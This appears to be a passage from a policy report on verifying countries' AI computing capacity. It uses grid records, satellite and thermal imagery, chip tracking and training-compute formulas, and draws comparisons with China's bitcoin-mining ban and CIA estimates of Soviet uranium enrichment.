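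| Cryptocurrency mine | Under 1 MW to 700 MW | Steady, but easy to switch off | Mostly fans, sometimes liquid | Anything from a farm supply to an own substation |
| Aluminium smelter | Hundreds of MW | Very steady | Hot exhaust gas, little chilling | Own high-voltage substation |
| Chip factory | Tens to hundreds of MW | Steady | Chillers and cooling towers | Own substation |
| Chemical plant | A few MW to hundreds of MW | Steady if production is continuous | Cooling towers | Own substation, often own generators |

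An aluminium smelter is the easiest of these to recognise, because ships or trains have to bring in raw material and take away metal. Its output also provides a check on its electricity use. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year should draw about 800 MW. If it draws 1,000 MW, something else on the site is probably using the other 200 MW. But the check can't reveal a 10 MW data centre, because that would add only about 1% to the smelter's consumption, and smelters differ in efficiency by more than that.

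Conventional data centres are the hardest users to rule out because they have the same kinds of buildings, cooling and backup generators as AI data centres. JLL estimates that AI uses only about a fifth of data-centre capacity. Many sites do both AI and other work, and Pilz and Heim's industry survey, *Compute at Scale* (2023), found that data centres used only for AI training were uncommon. A mixed site's metered electricity use gives an upper limit on its AI capacity, which could be a small fraction of that limit.

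Cooling equipment helps to identify large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100e needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In a survey of American commercial buildings, only 3% of those up to 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A small building with a row of towers is therefore unusual among shops and offices, but less so among factories, which the survey doesn't cover.

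Smaller sites have more ordinary cooling. At 1,000 H100e, operators can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100e, the site fits in a 12-metre container cooled by the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

A government can also hide the cooling of a large site. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, argued for moving the first plutonium plant to a lakeside because steam from cooling towers would reveal its location. An opponent had objected that the lake would help enemy pilots find the plant, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of a similar shape.

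### The number of candidates

Pilz and Heim estimated how many data centres of each size existed worldwide in 2023. The last two columns of the table below show what a site at the lower limit of each size range could hold if its owner filled it with AI chips. They use the previous section's conversion from power to H100e.

| Facility power | Data centres worldwide | Capacity with H100s | Capacity with B200s |
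|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 110–225 | 53,000 H100e | 93,000 H100e |
| Above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 5,300 H100e | 9,300 H100e |
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 53 H100e | 93 H100e |

Pilz and Heim give these as 70% intervals. They got the middle range by separately adding the low ends and the high ends of two others, 110–225 sites above 100 MW and 225–1,100 sites between 10 and 100 MW. The sum is probably wider than a true 70% interval, because the two actual counts are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. However, they expected to have missed many company-owned sites and many in China, and companies have built a great deal since 2023.

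An estimated 20% of the world's data centres were in China. If that share holds for large sites, China had roughly 70 to 265 above 10 MW. A Chinese official could inspect that many in a few months, but a foreign analyst would have to study each one from outside.

Near 0.1 MW, the candidates also include ordinary commercial buildings with refrigeration or telecommunications equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States in the millions. Most of them must draw less than 0.1 MW on average, because American commercial customers use about 1,400 TWh a year, enough for at most 1.6 million constant loads of that size. But even 100,000 candidates would be far too many to inspect.

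### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a test correctly flags 95% of hidden AI sites and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If one hidden site exists among 1,000 ordinary candidates, the test will produce about 50 false alarms and will probably also flag the hidden site. The chance that any particular alarm is the real one is then about 2%:

P = s × h / (s × h + f × n)

P is the chance that an alarm is real, s is the share of hidden sites that the test catches, h is the number of hidden sites, f is the false-alarm rate, and n is the number of ordinary candidates.

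| Hidden sites | Ordinary candidates | True finds | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 50 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 50,000 | 0.002% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 190 | 50 | 79% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 190 | 250 | 43% |

The last two rows describe the 2 GW hidden fleet from the previous section, divided into 200 sites of 10 MW each. A large share of the alarms would then be real, and inspecting a few dozen flagged sites would almost certainly uncover some hidden ones. The test is therefore much better at showing that a large hidden fleet exists than at finding a single hidden site.

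A second test with the same error rates would reduce the 50 false alarms to about 2.5 and raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 27%, but only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Tests for flat demand and for high demand at night would both flag the same cryptocurrency mines. Combining electricity records with satellite images should work better, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power.

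Another way to reduce false alarms is to look for the repeating pattern that training produces in a site's power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with this method, but the data were simulated, and other loads with a similar pattern also trigger the test.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining was a real-world test of whether a government can eliminate a type of computing from its territory. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to Bitcoin's public ledger. The ledger lets anyone estimate the miners' combined computing power, known as the hashrate, but doesn't record where the computers are.

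The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of bitcoin mining from location data supplied by mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power (South China Morning Post, *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*). China had more than three-quarters of the world's mining in September 2019, according to Citi Newsroom. Its share was already falling sharply before the June 2021 crackdown (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*).

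Cambridge's estimate of China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell to 0% in July and August 2021 and jumped to 22.3% in September, according to TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban*. Nobody could have moved or rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining in a month. The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* reports that the researchers thought a limitation of their method was the likelier explanation. Miners had probably stayed in China and connected through foreign proxy services, which made their computers appear to be abroad. If so, the mining missing from China's summer figures was counted in other countries' figures.

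The Block puts China's share of Bitcoin mining before the ban at about half. The world's hashrate fell 38% after the crackdown, so the ban closed or drove out many miners. By January 2022, the world's hashrate had recovered to a new high, and China's share was 21.1%, second to the United States at 37.8%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence*. Chinese mining was therefore at least two-fifths as large as just before the ban.

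Much of China's Bitcoin mining was still there years later. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* reports an industry estimate that puts China's share of the world's hashrate at 12% in 2026, and Kommersant's *Крипта стоит на месте* puts it at about 14% at the end of 2025. Kommersant also reports that Russia's mines have 2.3 to 2.7 GW of installed power and 13–17% of the world's hashrate. If Chinese machines are as efficient as Russian ones, China's remaining mines would need about 1.6 to 2.9 GW.

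That is about as much power as the hypothetical hidden AI fleet, in a country where state-owned companies run the grid and read the meters. The figures don't show how many mines the authorities missed, because local officials may have known about some and left them alone. Either way, access to the grid's records wasn't enough to end the mining. TRT World reports that Cambridge attributed the miners' survival mainly to small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

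An AI training cluster is probably harder to hide than a cryptocurrency mine. Mining computers hardly need to communicate with one another, so a miner can divide them among dozens of sheds and switch some off whenever an inspector is nearby. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Inference is more like mining, because a company can serve different users from separate small sites.

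Officials in the United States, where cryptocurrency mining is legal, have also had trouble measuring it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the EIA identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The agency estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity in 2023, a nearly fourfold range. Running all 10,275 MW constantly for a year would use 90 TWh, which is about the upper end of that estimate.

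Bitcoin mines can also become AI data centres, and Bitcoinist reports that some mining companies are leaving Bitcoin altogether for AI. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that a mine near Rockdale, Texas, considered the largest in the country, uses 700 MW. It counts as zero H100e while it mines Bitcoin, but the same power supply could support about 650,000 H100e if the site had B200s and suitable cooling. A heat-sensing satellite image of a mine at Rockdale showed which parts were active, but heat alone wouldn't show whether those parts contained mining machines or AI chips.

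### Measuring Soviet uranium enrichment from the power grid

In the 1950s the CIA used a region's power supply to estimate secret Soviet uranium enrichment, and was later able to check the result. Soviet plants enriched uranium for nuclear weapons by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and takes enormous amounts of electricity. A plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so CIA analysts wanted to know how much power reached the plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals.

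*The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's declassified account of the work, describes two approaches. The agency's economists estimated the region's total generation and subtracted ordinary consumption. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled Boston's power network, tried to work out how much power each transmission line carried.

In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in a Soviet magazine. A diagram on the wall showed the region's power stations, lines and substations, but censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm because he had seen the layout of its power lines in a trade journal. He then identified other stations by their number of generators, which a British delegation had reported for two of them.

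The rest of the work took months of comparing small details. One Soviet book said that a new line "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from the power station and reached Verkh Neyvinsk rather than Sverdlovsk, which showed that the line supplied the enrichment plant. By his own count, he used 103 newspaper and journal references, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 reports from delegations and about 25 photographs. Pictures from reconnaissance balloons helped confirm the lines' routes.

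In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the plant was receiving 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, or about half the consumption of the American enrichment complex at Oak Ridge. Three months later, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and analysts concluded that his figure was about 10% too high. Their figure was also an estimate from photographs, but it was based on much better evidence.

Reeves had several advantages that someone looking for hidden AI sites would lack. The CIA already knew where the enrichment plant was. One large power station supplied only that plant and another nuclear site, so he had little ordinary consumption to subtract. He also knew from Oak Ridge how much electricity a gaseous diffusion plant needed. He was less certain about the other nuclear site, which he thought used up to 100 MW. Analysts couldn't tell from its power use what that site did, and identified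 it as a weapons site only after the U-2 flight.

Even with a good power estimate, the CIA struggled to work out how much uranium the Soviet plants produced. Bukharin writes that by 1965 American intelligence knew the plants' power supply reasonably well but remained very uncertain about their efficiency. It had also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges, which need far less electricity for the same output. A pilot centrifuge plant had opened at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1957, and a full industrial plant was running by 1964. In July 1964, American intelligence still judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

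An analyst measuring a known AI site in China faces the same difficulty, because a gigawatt of Ascend 910Cs probably has about three times the computing capacity of a gigawatt of H20s. The analyst can measure the efficiency of an H20 bought legally elsewhere, much as the CIA used Oak Ridge, but still has to find out which chips the site uses.

### Power generated on site

Some data centres generate their own electricity and may not appear in grid records. For example, the proposed federal list of American utility customers using 50 MW or more could miss a data centre with its own gas turbines. The EIA's planned survey of data-centre operators would include it if the operator responded and reported the electricity it generated.

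Companies have ordinary reasons to generate their own power. According to Kommersant, newly connected industrial customers in Russia pay more than 5 roubles per kilowatt-hour, about twice what cryptocurrency miners pay on average worldwide, and many industrial miners are switching to gas generation. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make the practice normal. It would then be weak evidence that an owner was hiding something.

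On-site generation leaves other records if its fuel has to be delivered. A gas plant producing a constant 100 MW at 40% efficiency burns about 200 million cubic metres of gas a year. The pipeline company would bill somebody for that gas, so an analyst with access to its accounts could find the site. A hydroelectric dam or a reactor needs no such deliveries. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which is enough to run a large data centre.

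A government could also evade detection by putting the data centre inside an existing power plant, a method listed in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a 1,000 MW coal plant normally uses 60 MW for its own pumps and fans and sends 940 MW to the grid. A 10 MW data centre on the site would reduce the supply to the grid to 930 MW. The electricity delivered per tonne of coal would fall by about 1%, which worn equipment or poorer coal could also cause.

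## Estimating the power of individual data centres from outside

Outside analysts can rarely see a data centre's meter readings or fuel bills, but they can buy satellite photographs of it. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and large sites usually keep their cooling equipment outdoors. Analysts can count and measure this equipment to estimate how much power the site can use. Epoch AI has published its version of the method, along with many of its corrections.

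### Finding the site

Analysts find most sites by reading company announcements, news reports, permits and social media posts, which may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land. They recognised the data centres because the buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

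Three outdoor features help distinguish a modern AI data centre from a factory or warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Substations are a less useful clue in China and the United Arab Emirates, where they are often indoors.

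These features don't always distinguish AI buildings from older ones on the same campus. According to Cleanview, a commercial data-centre tracker, Meta opened five buildings at its Prometheus site in Ohio between 2020 and 2023, before it switched to designs for AI. Epoch AI originally counted five buildings there, probably the same ones, towards the site's AI capacity. It removed them in April 2026 after hearing from an industry expert, according to its *Changelog*.

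Analysts can use permits to check what they see in the photographs. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and size. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power. But some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup than that, so an estimate based on generators alone could be far too low.

### From fans to megawatts

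Epoch AI converts a count of cooling units into power with two formulas:

IT power = n × q / k

Facility power = IT power × P

Here n is the number of cooling units and q is the heat each can remove. As before, P is the ratio of facility power to IT power. The cooling overhead, k, allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, and is between 1 and P. Epoch AI estimates q from the type of unit, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products.

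One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. With a P of 1.2, the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling at the industry's standard rate, within 1% of the model's estimate.

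Most estimates are less precise. Where Epoch AI could check the model's results against another figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI also adjusted the model to fit its reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW, or 86,000 to 169,000 H100e if the site uses B200s.

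Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious outdoor fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

### Eight buildings in Abilene

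OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight similar buildings with rows of air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans. Epoch AI has six estimates of the site's facility power, some based on reported figures and others on its cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

Eight buildings at 147 MW each would need 1,176 MW. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the companies behind the site expected it to use 1.2 GW, about 2% more. Epoch AI used reported power figures when choosing its estimate, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. The highest of the six values would have given 1,520 MW.

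Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, puts the site at 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100e. The power figure helps to check reported chip counts. Heise gives the planned total as 400,000 GB200 boards, or 800,000 Blackwell chips. At about 2,090 watts of IT power per B200, 800,000 chips would need 1,670 MW, more than the whole site's supply, while 400,000 would need 836 MW, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Heise's figure of 800,000 is probably a double count. A GB200 board holds two chips, but Epoch AI has found that industry sources giving a number of "GB200" chips usually mean single B200s.

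### When the chips start running

Epoch AI has had more trouble estimating dates than power at Abilene. Its timeline showed the site reaching 600 MW, or about four buildings, on 1 April 2026. Three weeks later, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that only 200 MW of IT power was running. Epoch AI converted this to about 300 MW of facility power, or two buildings, which was about half of what its timeline had shown.

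Epoch AI moved its estimated date for reaching 600 MW to late May, which was probably still too early. Building permits had given March as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings, but they weren't yet online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. A photograph can show a finished roof and a full set of chillers while engineers are still installing the servers inside.

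Moving fans are better evidence that a building has started operating. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different instant, so spinning blades leave coloured traces in the image. Warm, damp air from a cooling tower can also form a visible cloud. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses both signs to date the opening of buildings at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia.

| Date of image | Evidence | IT power in use | H100e |
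|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Building 4 has cooling towers, but no vapour and a crane overhead | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turning at Building 4, with cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Epoch AI lowers its capacity estimates for the Horinger buildings because turning fans don't show how full a building is. It bases the adjustment on a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the area. If the rate is lower at Huawei's own buildings, the estimates are too high.

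Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 18% of the IT power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because it assumes that Horinger uses less efficient Ascend chips. The photographs support the power estimate much more directly than the capacity estimate.

### Where photographs contradicted announcements

The Federation of American Scientists compared photographs with company statements about a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, said it had broken ground on a site with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site, which supported the claim.

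On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the site's steel structures were complete, but a photograph from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame visible from above was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The images also showed that the site could not open by September 2025, as Khazna had originally planned. Its April statement had already moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

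An analyst who accepted the original date would have added 100 MW to the country's capacity for the end of 2025. With B200s, that would be about 93,000 H100e if the 100 MW was facility power, or 120,000 if it was IT power. None of those chips could have been running, because builders were still working on the roof in November 2025.

American announcements can be just as misleading. Fermi America's website said it had finished the first stage of construction at the Project Matador data centre, but Cleanview reported that satellite images from around April 2026 showed that none of the data-centre buildings had begun to go up.

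The federation's second case was the first Colossus data centre in Memphis, where it identified three substations. The local utility had given the capacities of two as 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the federation inferred that it had a similar capacity. The utility later confirmed that it planned to supply another 150 MW through a new substation. This worked because the federation could compare the third substation with a neighbouring one of known capacity. The approach could be much less accurate elsewhere.

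The site also got power from temporary gas turbines. The company had been offered permits for 15, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. It began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. An analyst who looked only at the grid supply in May 2025 would have found 150 MW, enough for about 80,000 H100s, at a site with a stated capacity of 200,000 chips.

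The federation also reports that Epoch AI's estimates of the site's power, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. At a cooling ratio of 1.4, that is enough for roughly 100,000 to 250,000 H100s. The range includes the stated number of chips but is too wide to confirm it.

Pictures taken before the roof goes on may show the layout of the rows of racks. The federation considers satellite images better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes on the outside.

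### What heat images add

Thermal cameras can show whether equipment at a finished site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a site started operating and to identify its cooling and power equipment. The federation suggests that satellites could do similar work, and points to HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026. HotSat-2 can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across, which is fine enough to compare the buildings on a large campus but too coarse to show most individual fans.

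Estimating a site's power in megawatts from a heat image is harder. Cooling towers remove much of their heat by evaporating water, so their surface temperature is a poor measure of the total heat removed. An image also captures only one moment, when the site may be unusually busy or partly idle. As with the Bitcoin mine at Rockdale, heat doesn't show what kind of computer is running.

### What the databases leave out

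Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. When its database launched in November 2025, the 13 American sites in it held about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of the world total at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten still give 15% in their 2026 paper, but apply it to the later world total of 20.2 million H100e. The 2.5 million is 12% of that total.

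According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity by September 2026. A later edition has 96 sites, and Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it may miss many sites below 100 MW that together hold a lot of chips.

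*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) lists 403 large American sites, with candidates checked against aerial and satellite images. Where a site had no power figure, the study estimated one with a model that used floor area, climate and other features. Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* reports that the study's 142 sites in Virginia used the equivalent of about 15% of the state's electricity sales. But Dominion Energy, the largest seller in the state, said data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold. The two percentages have different bases, but the gap suggests the list missed a large share of the demand.

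Epoch AI also maintains a database of GPU clusters, which includes the AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Its more than 500 entries are based mainly on company disclosures and press reports rather than photographs. It covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, according to Tech Jack Solutions. It is therefore more useful for studying how the leading systems have changed than for adding up a country's capacity.

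Coverage of China is especially thin. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September edition were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Permits are less consistently available outside the United States, so analysts have fewer documents to check against the images. Local records can still help, as at Horinger, where Epoch AI used a local government notice about one building's completion to estimate that the building would start operating in December 2026.

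Uneven coverage can distort a comparison between countries even when every site estimate is correct. Suppose one country has 10 million H100e and another has 2 million. If analysts find 60% of the first country's capacity and 10% of the second's, they will record 6 million and 200,000, a ratio of 30 to 1 instead of the true 5 to 1.

Published estimates of the gap between US and Chinese computing capacity vary a good deal. According to Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, the United States has 77.6% of the capacity in GPU clusters with known locations and performance, and China has 10.8%, about a sevenfold difference. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites shares from Epoch AI that imply a fivefold difference and a RAND assessment that the difference could be as much as tenfold. A list of known Chinese sites can support a lower limit for China's capacity, but analysts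 can't use it to establish China's share of the world total unless they also know how much of each country's capacity the data cover.

### How small a site analysts can find

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. Their evidence is a 2025 study in which Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

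Four missed sites are too few to estimate the detection limit precisely. The largest of them was 3.2 MW, so the results don't show whether sites between 3.2 and 10 MW can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open study, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The limit in H100e also depends on the chips, since 10 MW of facility power can run far more H100e if the chips are B200s rather than H20s. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about 19 MW, so if detection depends on power and cooling, it would be easier to find than the paper's round number suggests.

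Recognising a data centre in a photograph is also easier than finding one in a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large sites without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. The classifier's perfect score above 10 MW therefore doesn't mean a national search would find every site that large.

These results all assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if their owners try to hide them, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A single missed site at the upper end of that range would have more computing capacity than Epoch AI estimates for Horinger.

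### Whether to track chips or buildings

These limits are one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. They add that chips are closer to what an AI agreement would regulate. They recommend monitoring both, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly argued in late 2024 that imagery reveals little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The federation accepts that photographs can't show chips, but argues that analysts can use them to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. The evidence from Abilene and Ajman supports the federation on both points, provided analysts have other records to compare with the images.

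*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments track chip supply and use power monitoring, open-source research, whistleblowers and inspections. The agreement would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s need about 30 kW of facility power, roughly a three-hundredth of the 10 MW detection limit, so governments couldn't enforce that rule with satellite images.

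Chip tracking is the stronger method for new chips if manufacturers and governments cooperate. It helps less with chips already in use, or with a country that makes its own chips and doesn't share its records. A foreign analyst studying Huawei can estimate its production but can't follow each chip to a data centre, so photographs of large sites are a useful second source.

That check works best in megawatts. A site's H100e figure often depends on its owner's known chip purchases, so it partly repeats the sales estimate, while a power estimate based on cooling equipment doesn't. If only one company uses a chip, and its known sites could draw far more power than all the chips it is thought to own would need, then the chip count is too low, or some of the buildings are empty or hold something else.

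## From capacity to training runs

The number of chips a country has limits the size of the models it can train. The largest run that a group of chips could complete is:

C = N × s × u × t

C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and s is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. Utilisation, u, is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

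An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits, the usual precision for training. If 100,000 H100s run for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation, the result is:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about the size of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which at 40% utilisation gives 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

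Developers seldom publish their utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for Chinese developers because the H800 has slower memory and connections than the H100. At those rates, 100,000 H800s would complete 1.2 to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Denain and Wu give 5–20% for this stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

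Training at 8 bits would raise the result. Denain and Wu assume an H800 runs at about 1.5 times its 16-bit speed at 8 bits, but only one model in their sample was trained that way.

An estimate in H100e works in the formula as long as the chips gain as much speed from 8-bit arithmetic as the H100 does. Using 16-bit speeds avoids the uncertainty about the 8-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C. At 16 bits, the 910C is about 0.77 times as fast as an H100.

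### Why the result is a ceiling

The formula assumes that every chip works on the same training run for the whole period. The next table applies it to Norland, the invented country from the first section, assuming that all its chips are H100s and run for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Chips included | Number | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| All chips that Norland's firms can use | 150,000 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
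| Chips training for its firms, at home and abroad | 35,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chips training for its firms abroad | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chips training for its firms at home | 15,000 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Even the figures in the last two rows could be too high, because several companies may be training separate models. At this utilisation, 150,000 chips could not complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within 90 days, but the chip count is no evidence that anyone in Norland has trained a large model.

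Large developers have far more capacity than their biggest runs need. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity five American developers were using at the end of 2025. It also shows the largest training run each could have completed in 90 days by stopping all other work.

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval | Ceiling for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
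| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at that time if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. Their share of the total was therefore 38% to 51%.

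Much of the rest belongs to companies that don't train the largest models. They use their chips to recommend videos, choose advertisements or run models that other companies have released, or they rent them to cloud customers. Google owned around 5 million H100e, but its AI laboratory probably used only about a third of that. A national total includes all of these chips.

### Experiments, inference and the final run

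Even at an AI developer, the training run that produces a released model uses a small part of the computing. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | Spending on computing for R&D | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
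| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest paid for experiments, training data generated by other models, and models the companies never released. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so final runs took about 7% of its computing budget. Final runs probably made up a somewhat higher share of the operations performed, because chips are idle more often during experiments.

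A final training run can still occupy many of a developer's chips while it lasts. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 is about 63,000 H100s for four months in 2024. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100e that year, so it probably had around 200,000 in the summer. The run would have used about a third of OpenAI's chips for a third of the year, or roughly a tenth of the year's capacity. An inspector might have found a third of the chips training GPT-4.5 in July but none in December.

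More capacity doesn't always lead to larger runs. OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the final run for GPT-5, released that August, was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better results per dollar. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods could match the same performance with about a tenth of the computing in the first stage of training.

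The additional chips were in use, since OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But an analyst who assumed that training runs grow in line with capacity would have wrongly expected a larger training run. Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more computing than GPT-4.5.

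### Chips that don't work well together

A large run also needs fast connections between its chips. Mixed hardware is inefficient because every chip has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. Suppose a cluster has 50,000 H100s and 50,000 chips that are half as fast. Their combined capacity is 75,000 H100e, but if engineers give every chip the same amount of work, the cluster runs only as fast as 50,000 H100s. Giving the faster chips more work would recover some of the loss but make the software more complicated.

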